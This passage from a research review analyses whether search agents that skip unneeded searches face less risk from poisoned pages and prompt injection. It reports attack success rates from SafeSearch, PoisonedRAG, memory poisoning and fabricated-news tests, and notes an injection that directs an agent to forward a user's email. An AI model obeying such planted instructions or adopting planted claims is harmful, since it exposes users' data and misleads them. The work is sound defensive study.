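Many unneeded searches are for facts that the model already knows, such as Claude Shannon's birth date. Plenty of good pages state such facts, so skipping these searches probably reduces exposure to bad content by less than their number suggests. Other unneeded searches are for things that nobody knows, such as the coordinates of Atlantis. Skipping those may reduce exposure by more than their number suggests, because much of the web content about them is nonsense. Nobody has measured how common each kind is.

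A search can also affect later searches in the same task. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences, points out that a poisoned document can influence what an agent retrieves next. According to Xie and colleagues, noisy results seem to make agents search more. An agent that skips its first search also avoids any later searches the first would have prompted.

### More searches can help an agent recover

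The strongest evidence against searching less comes from the SafeSearch tests. Dong and colleagues put one bad page in the results of the first search and varied how many searches GPT-4.1-mini could make. In one version the model could stop before the limit, and in the other it had to use every search. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Agent design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
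|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool, free to stop early | 74.56% | 74.00% | 74.33% |
| Search tool, must use every search | 49.89% | 43.67% | 36.67% |
| Deep research, free to stop early | 63.22% | 58.29% | 57.00% |
| Deep research, must use every search | 59.44% | 56.44% | 46.16% |

Raising the search limit had no effect on the agent with a search tool when it could stop early, because it usually stopped after too few searches. Requiring it to use all three searches cut the success rate by a third, and requiring nine instead of three cut it by about another quarter.

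Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to cross-checking. Suppose a user asks which antivirus program is best, and one page in the first set of results praises an obscure product. If the agent answers immediately, it may repeat the recommendation because no other page answers the question so directly. If it searches for independent reviews of the product, it may find poor test results or nothing at all, either of which is a reason to doubt the page.

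Extra pages also help when the model can't make a follow-up search. In the design with one fixed search before every answer, the attack success rate was higher when the search returned fewer results. As Dong and colleagues raised the limit on text from each page, the success rate against Qwen3-8B rose and then fell. A very low limit cuts off part of the bad page, and a high one lets in more text from the good pages.

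The test understates the risk of extra searches, because only the first one returns the planted page. In real use, the ninth search could return the bad page, just before the agent answers. When Dong and colleagues moved the planted page from the first of three searches to the last, the attack success rate rose. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that material did more damage when it arrived late.

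Most searches in these tests were also useful. Dong and colleagues deliberately set each threat at a time after the models' training, and typical questions are about current tax credits or the side effects of a newly approved medicine. The results are therefore good evidence against cutting useful searches, but they do not show that an agent becomes safer by looking up what it already knows.

### Weighing exposure against susceptibility

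The SafeSearch tests and the exposure formula don't contradict each other, because the tests measure only susceptibility and the formula gives only exposure. If $S(n)$ is the agent's susceptibility when it reads $n$ pages, its overall chance of being misled is $E(n)\,S(n)$. Tripling the number of pages lowers this chance only if

$$\frac{S(3n)}{S(n)} < \frac{E(n)}{E(3n)}.$$

If bad pages are rare and independent, the right-hand side is close to one third, so susceptibility would have to fall by about two-thirds to offset the extra exposure. In the SafeSearch tests, tripling the required searches from three to nine cut susceptibility by about a quarter. But if bad pages are heavily clustered, exposure hardly rises with further searches, and even a small fall in susceptibility makes the extra searches worthwhile.

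These figures come from different settings, so multiplying them would not give a realistic estimate of risk. The one-quarter reduction comes from one 2025 model, tested on cases chosen because they had already misled another model. The 4.3% figure is for low-quality sites, many of which would not mislead an agent the way the planted pages did.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured exposure and susceptibility in the same systems, which read recent news and forecast events. They attacked each question with one made-up news article. The simplest system makes one search and reads five passages. The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents that can each make up to six searches, followed by a supervisor that can make three more. A system from xAI, based on its model Grok, averages eight separate forecasts, each made with up to six searches. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the two larger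 systems from their published descriptions.

The researchers added the made-up article to the news archive and let the systems search as usual. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of runs that found the article. The second is the share of forecasts that switched from opposing the article's direction to supporting it.

| Type of question | One search | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
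| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

In a separate test, the researchers placed the article in each system's context. The AIA Forecaster then reversed fewer forecasts than the simple system on all four types of question, for example 54% versus 80% on stocks. As in SafeSearch, the system that searched more was less susceptible. But it was also much more likely to find the article on its own, so overall it reversed as many forecasts as the simple system on stocks and more on the other three types.

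The comparison does not isolate the effect of searching, because the systems also use different models and combine their forecasts differently. Each archive held fewer than 5,000 passages, so the article was much easier to find than it would be on the open web. The simple system reversed 33% of its stock forecasts but found the article in only 17% of runs, so some forecasts presumably change between runs even without an attack.

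A forecaster can't avoid this risk by skipping searches. Without retrieval, all five models in the study answered "unknown" to about 20 questions on dated events from 2026.

### When the necessary search is the dangerous one

Attackers can choose their subjects, and they have good reason to prefer recent or obscure ones, like the fake software library that Zscaler found. An agent has to search for information on such subjects, so skipping unneeded searches doesn't protect it there.

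More searching may not help much either. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that solve computer-security exercises using other people's write-ups. They added one write-up containing a false claim and found that the claim's effect depended on what the agent could check it against. Agents tended to reject claims that the available program code contradicted. When a check required the model's own knowledge, the newer of two Claude models rejected some claims that the older one accepted. Agents with neither kind of evidence consistently adopted the claim.

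When Park and colleagues withheld the correct write-ups in one comparison, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted the false claim in all nine exercises they attempted, and Claude did so in all five it attempted. Retrieving several sources helped when better evidence existed, but it helped less with newly discovered flaws that few people had written about, because cross-checking requires at least one good page.

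These results suggest that false facts may be less dangerous in unneeded searches than in needed ones, because a model that already knows the answer can check the page against it, as in Rousseau and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia topics. If so, skipping an unneeded search prevents fewer errors than the exposure formula implies. However, the model's knowledge does not reliably protect it, because the PoisonedRAG attack also worked on facts that the model knew.

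Knowing the subject doesn't help in the same way against planted instructions. A model that knows Shannon's birth date is no better at resisting an instruction on the same page to forward the user's email. An injection on a given page is therefore about as dangerous in an unneeded search as in a needed one. This makes the case for skipping unneeded searches strongest for agents that have private data and can act on the user's behalf.

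### One bad page among many good ones

A single bad page can mislead a model even when many other pages surround it. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) placed one adversarial passage among a growing number of ordinary retrieved passages and found that the added passages did not easily weaken its effect. *TriShieldRAG* cites an earlier test in which attacks still succeeded 41% of the time when the system retrieved 50 documents.

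One likely reason is that most of the extra documents are irrelevant to the question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined this with 13 attacks. For most questions in the Natural Questions set, only one of the top five results contained the correct answer. Retrieving more texts added mostly irrelevant ones, and most attacks stayed highly effective.

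The researchers then added more texts with correct answers to the collection. The success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added still more. Retrieving more texts from these larger collections also brought in more poisoned ones, but most attacks did not become more successful. Unpoisoned pages can therefore protect an agent, but only if they contain the right answer.

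If extra pages can't be relied on to neutralise a bad one, keeping the bad one out matters more, especially when it contains planted instructions that lead to actions. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that an injection aimed at a deep research agent only has to be read and does not need to induce a click. If the agent sends a private message as soon as it has read the page, a contradictory page in the next search comes too late. Later searches can help when the damage is confined to the final answer, as in SafeSearch, where GPT-4.1-mini resisted most prompt injections as a deep research agent.

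### Email, files and stored memory

Web search is only one of the routes by which bad content reaches an agent. An office assistant that never searches the web still reads emails and files from strangers. Suppose that during a day's work an agent has a 20% chance of meeting a bad document through search and an independent 30% chance of meeting one through email. Its total exposure is

$$1 - (1-0.2)(1-0.3) = 44\%.$$

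If skipping searches lowers the first route's figure by 30%, to 14%, the total falls by only about 10%, to about 40%. The agent therefore still needs other protection, such as permissions limited to the task.

Some agents also keep a database of past tasks and solutions and look up similar entries for each new task. Zhang, Xin and colleagues planted malicious entries in such a database and tested seven models. An attack designed for agent memory succeeded 83% of the time against GPT-4o and 4% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PoisonedRAG, adapted to attack agent memory, succeeded 25% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against Claude. Searching the web less doesn't protect against malicious entries already in memory, though it may stop a bad web page from adding another.

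### The cost of a missed search

Skipping a search doesn't harm the answer only if the search was unneeded. An agent that misjudges this may answer from outdated knowledge. Every model that Xie and colleagues tested answered more questions correctly with a search tool, so cutting searches indiscriminately could reduce accuracy considerably.

Let $m$ be the chance that a search turns a right answer into a wrong one because of a bad page, and $c$ the chance that it corrects a wrong answer. If all wrong answers are equally harmful, skipping the search makes sense only when

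$$c < m.$$

If 1% of searches mislead the agent, for instance, it should skip a search only when that search has less than a 1% chance of correcting an error. This standard is easy to meet for famous birth dates but hard to meet for questions near the limit of the model's knowledge.

The chance that planted instructions in any one search lead to a hijacking is probably thousands of times smaller. Avoiding that risk would rarely justify giving up a useful search, unless a hijacking would be far more harmful than a wrong answer. For example, an agent that can move money might reasonably skip a search about a trivial matter even if its answer is slightly worse.

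### The nearest thing to a direct test

The most direct test would take one agent, reduce its unneeded searches, and compare the attack success rate before and after. No published study appears to do this. The closest is another experiment by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, who ran the same attacks on several retrieval designs, including Adaptive-RAG and FLARE. Unlike an ordinary RAG system, Adaptive-RAG decides how to retrieve based on the question, and FLARE starts writing an answer and retrieves only when the model is unsure what comes next.

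| Measure, on Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | Adaptive-RAG | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of PoisonedRAG | 62% | 55% | 11% |
| Success rate of a prompt injection attack | 94% | 94% | 4% |
| Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | 27% | 27% | 65% |
| The same, with many correct texts added | 89% | 87% | 77% |

Zhang, Xin and colleagues say FLARE resists attacks because it skips unnecessary retrieval, and they call adaptive retrieval a promising defence. This is the best published support for the argument that searching less makes an agent safer. Adaptive-RAG, which can also skip retrieval, did little better than the ordinary system, presumably because it still retrieved documents for most of the targeted questions.

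However, FLARE also searches differently from the ordinary system. It can use its own draft text as the query, whereas the attackers had written their documents to match the user's question. When the researchers tested a system that rewrites each question to fit the conversation, the success rate of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 44%, and they attributed the drop to the changed queries. Different queries may also explain some of FLARE's resistance. The systems also searched a fixed collection, which is easier to poison thoroughly than the results of a web search.

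In the last row of the table, where many correct texts were available, FLARE scored 12 points below the ordinary system, so it evidently skipped some useful retrievals as well as unneeded ones. An agent that skipped only unneeded searches would avoid this loss. If that row fairly represents conditions without effective attacks, FLARE would give more correct answers overall only if attackers targeted more than about 24% of the questions, and the rate on the open web is surely much lower.

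A better experiment would add bad pages to a search index at a realistic rate, instead of adding one to every set of results, and run the same agent with and without its unneeded searches. It should measure exposure and attack success as well as accuracy, since accuracy alone can hide the harm. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the made-up article barely changed the forecasters' average accuracy because the direction the attacker chose was sometimes right.

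## How can an agent be made to search only when it needs to?

Training has reduced unneeded searches more than instructions have. Asking one research agent to limit its tool calls cut them by at most 12% and lowered its accuracy on all four tests, while training the same agent cut them by 17% to 58% and raised its accuracy. But a badly designed reward can make a model stop searching almost entirely. The studies of trained agents measured efficiency and accuracy, but apparently none tested the agents with malicious documents.

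### Instructions and search limits

The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tried three such changes on their test set, in which half of the questions have no proper answer. They told the model that it may decline to answer, gave it examples of declining, or had it first judge whether the question was answerable. They also tried a fourth remedy, which left the instructions unchanged but added ten artificial documents per question to the collection, with signs that the question had no answer. The table shows averages for six models. TPC is the average number of tokens used per correct response.

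| Remedy | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Permission to decline | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The three prompts raised correct abstention by 11.5 percentage points on average and lowered answer accuracy by about 1.6 points. At these rates, a prompt increases the total number of correct responses only if more than about one question in eight is unanswerable. Accuracy fell further for some models, including Llama-3.3-70B, which lost 5.5 points when given permission to decline.

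The drop in TPC also overstates the savings, because TPC falls when more responses are correct, even if the agent does the same amount of work. Multiplying each model's TPC by its share of correct responses gives the average work per question. By this estimate, letting the agent decline saved about 19%, adding the examples saved 13%, and having it judge answerability first saved only 2%.

The added documents had little effect, perhaps because they ranked poorly or because ordinary pages outnumbered them. A developer also can't add pages to the whole web, and attackers can use similar documents to stop a system from answering. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested three attacks meant to make a system refuse to answer, and these succeeded against an ordinary RAG system on 59% to 87% of questions.

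Xie, Gopinath and colleagues conclude that their remedies help somewhat, but that models still cannot search rationally and a real solution may require changes to training.

A limit on the number of searches is easier to enforce, since software can block further queries. In the same study, a limit of about seven searches would not have lowered o4-mini's accuracy on answerable questions. But a limit doesn't prevent a needless first search, and the right number varies widely between tasks. One research agent averaged 64 rounds of tool use per question on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, so a limit suited to quiz questions would prevent most of that work.

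*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, and compared a prompt with training. The prompt told the agent to avoid irrelevant information and repeated checking, and to control its number of tool calls. Each table cell gives accuracy and the average number of rounds.

| Test | Original agent | With the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 71.3%, 14.3 | 67.6%, 12.5 | 79.0%, 5.9 |
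| BrowseComp | 41.0%, 63.7 | 37.3%, 62.8 | 44.7%, 47.6 |
| GAIA | 68.2%, 20.6 | 66.3%, 18.7 | 70.9%, 10.6 |
| HLE | 35.8%, 23.9 | 34.9%, 23.9 | 37.6%, 19.8 |

Some of the accuracy gained in training may come from the extra practice. Even so, the prompt performed poorly on both measures. Its advice against repeated checking is also questionable where pages may contain false claims, because cross-checking can expose those claims.

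### Searching when the model is unsure

Confidence-based retrieval is meant to trigger a search only when the model lacks the answer. FLARE, from 2023, is an early example. In Self-RAG, from the same year, the model decides when to retrieve and then assesses the quality of the results (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *LightSearcher*). According to *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Adaptive-RAG, from 2024, uses a small trained classifier to judge how complex a question is and then chooses a retrieval strategy to match.

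A question's complexity is an imperfect guide to whether it needs a search. "Who is the mayor of this village?" is a simple question that most models can't answer from memory, while a long question about several famous people may need no search at all.

Confidence is a more relevant signal, but using it still requires choosing a threshold below which the agent searches. Setting the threshold too high causes many needless searches, while setting it too low makes the agent skip useful ones. Lan and colleagues argue that fixed rules and thresholds adapt poorly to varied questions. The right threshold can also change as a model learns. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between training steps 100 and 300.

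### Why a flat penalty fails

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, nearly every attempt included a search by training step 50. Eventually, about half of the searches came when the agent already had enough evidence.

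Subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's reward for every search sharply reduced the number of searches in one experiment, but accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

The way these systems compare attempts helps to explain the failure. All of the studies discussed here in detail use GRPO, an algorithm that converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage,

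$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a hard question and gets both wrong. It searched three times in one attempt and not at all in the other. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are −0.15 and 0, which become advantages of −1 and +1. If one answer had been right and the other wrong, with no searches in either, the rewards of 1 and 0 would have produced the same two advantages, +1 and −1. The model is therefore pushed away from searching as strongly as it would be pushed towards a right answer, and this happens on questions where it needs help.

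Xie, Wang and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. Their reward multiplies a score for correctness (1 or 0) by scores for using few tools and few tokens, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. When they removed the correctness score, an agent built on Qwen3-30B almost stopped using tools. On GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions, its rounds per question fell from 20.1 to 0.07 and its accuracy from 69.9% to 13.6%.

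### How SAAS chooses what to penalise

Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, sets the penalty according to whether the question needs a search. During training, the model attempts each question eight times, four with search switched off and four with it available. If at least two of the attempts without search succeed, the question counts as needing no search. If all four fail but at least one attempt with search available succeeds, it counts as needing search. Any other result leaves it unclear whether the question needs search.

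Let $N$ be the number of searches in an attempt and $N_{\min}$ the smallest number in any correct attempt with search available. A fully correct answer earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha N & \text{if the question needs no search,} \\ 1 - \alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min}) & \text{if it needs search,} \\ 1 & \text{if this is unclear,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$.

If a correct run makes three searches when one would have been enough, two are surplus and the reward is $1 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.90$. If the question needed no search, all three are surplus and the reward is $1 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.85$. If the need for search was unclear, the reward is the full 1.00.

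An answer that is not fully correct earns partial credit for the words it shares with the right answer, with no penalty for needless searches. The agent therefore gains nothing by giving up early on a question it can't yet answer. However, the rule can score a less exact answer higher. After five needless searches, an exact two-word answer earns 0.75, while the same answer with one extra word incurs no penalty and earns 0.80.

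SAAS also delays the penalty until accuracy has stopped improving, so that the model first learns to search well. With the penalty in place from the start, a 3-billion-parameter model made slightly fewer searches (0.95 per question instead of 1.13), but its accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%.

They tested three small models on seven question sets, including TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They compared the results with those of the same models trained only to give correct answers.

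| Model | Searches per question | Fewer searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.26 → 1.13 | 50% | 46.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.94 → 0.97 | 67% | 50.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 → 1.25 | 43% | 53.6% → 52.8% |

SAAS greatly reduces unnecessary searches with a small average loss in accuracy, but much over-searching remains. Models trained only for correct answers searched on every question they could have answered unaided, while those trained with SAAS still searched on 46% to 61% of them. In the same tests, the 7B model trained with HiPRAG, an earlier method that also penalises unnecessary searches, searched on all such questions, although it was about one point more accurate overall than the 7B model trained with SAAS.

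### LightSearcher and training for confidence

LightSearcher, by Lan and colleagues, also compares each run with the shortest successful one. If a run makes $m$ searches and the fewest recorded in any earlier correct run on that question is $n$, a correct answer earns

$$R = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\,m-n)},$$

where $F$ measures the overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1, and must reach 0.8 for the answer to count as correct. Below that, the second term disappears. For an exact answer after three searches, the reward is 0.61 if one search was enough and 0.55 if none was needed, so the penalty is much harsher than in SAAS. But a correct answer always earns more than an incorrect one, which avoids the oddity in the SAAS rule.

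In LightSearcher's second component, a language model compares good and bad runs every five training steps and writes advice for later attempts. The trained agent no longer needs this advice. Across four sets of 1,000 questions each, LightSearcher on Qwen2.5-7B made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an agent rewarded mainly for correct answers. Accuracy rose on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and fell slightly on Natural Questions and MuSiQue.

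The advice mattered as much as the penalty in the new reward. On HotpotQA, ordinary training gave an answer score of 51.3 with 2.16 searches per question. The new reward alone cut searches to 1.03 but lowered the score to 49.3. Adding the advice and an example of a good run raised the score to 54.1, with 1.62 searches per question.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues reward confidence instead of counting searches. They measure confidence as the lowest probability that the model assigned to any token in its search queries. A run earns 1 if its answer is correct and it either made no searches or had a confidence of at least 0.4. Otherwise it earns 0. This method favours searches when the model is sure of its query, whereas FLARE searches when the model is unsure of its answer.

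They continued training a 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 in this way and tested it on the same seven sets of questions as SAAS. It gave exactly the right answer 34.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% after the same extra training with an ordinary reward. The share of search steps that were unneeded fell only slightly, from 21.1% to 19.9%. The error rate on steps without a search, which measures under-searching, fell more, from 42.0% to 34.7%. They do not report how many searches the method saved. The method also has to start from a model that can already search, because models trained with this reward from the beginning did not learn to search effectively.

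The methods have different baselines and test different things, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. SAAS saves the most searches, and the confidence reward mainly makes the agent more accurate. Other recent results suggest that an agent can make fewer tool calls without losing accuracy. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), an agent that works with images and text made 1.89 tool calls per question on search tasks, compared with 2.54 for a similar agent, and scored higher (60.6 versus 58.1).

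### When an agent searches too little

When an agent searches less, it may be dropping needed searches as well as unneeded ones, and a developer who tracks only over-searching would miss this. For example, if 500 of 1,000 questions need a search, an agent that searches on all of them makes 500 unneeded searches. Suppose that after training it searches on only 400 questions, 350 of which need a search. Unneeded searches have fallen by 90%, from 500 to 50, but the agent now fails to search on 150 questions that need one.

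Under-searching would show up first on questions that require several facts, and the SAAS results show signs of it. On TriviaQA, whose questions usually need one fact, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.26 searches to 0.56 with no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require two articles, the model's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. Most of that loss is not visible in the average over all seven datasets.

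Another sign is that an agent gives up on hard questions. Agents usually search more on questions they get wrong. LightSearcher did the reverse on MuSiQue, the hardest of its four test sets, averaging 1.26 searches on questions it got wrong and 1.34 on those it got right. Lan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty led the model to stop searching early.

Outdated answers are a third sign, but these tests would probably not reveal them. Suppose a model is asked who leads a country and names the person who held office in 2018. That answer is correct according to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so SAAS would label the question as needing no search and penalise looking it up. The trained agent might then give the same answer without searching years later, after the leader has changed. To catch such errors, a developer could take questions the agent answered without searching, force a search of current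 pages, and count how often the answer improves.

Some developers now design the reward to discourage under-searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, gives a bonus for more tool calls, because an agent may have to try several wordings before it finds the right page. Each call adds 0.5% of the accuracy reward, up to 15% at 30 calls, and an answer that earns no credit gets no bonus. *DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026) encourages fewer calls when the answer is right and more when it is wrong.

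### Training on clean documents

The studies of SAAS, LightSearcher, SlimSearcher and the confidence reward do not appear to include tests with malicious documents. Of the methods in this section, only the older FLARE and Adaptive-RAG have such results, from Zhang, Xin and colleagues. FLARE resisted both attacks that plant false answers and attacks meant to make a system refuse to answer. The refusal attacks succeeded on 2% to 5% of questions against FLARE. Against Adaptive-RAG, they succeeded on 64% to 87%, about as often as against the ordinary system.

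Clean training documents could also create a weakness. SAAS and LightSearcher measure runs against the shortest successful one, so a second search that only confirms the first lowers the agent's reward. If the first page is nearly always true during training, such checks rarely help, and the agent may well learn to stop after one page. *CRISP* (2026) depends less on the shortest run because a separate model judges which steps contributed to the evidence, but that model could also class a confirming search as redundant.

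If some training pages were false, the rule in SAAS might allow an agent to search again to check what it had read. An agent that believed a false first page would answer wrongly, and its run would not count towards the minimum. If every correct run needed a second search to expose the false page, $N_{\min}$ would be two, and the rule would not penalize the second search.
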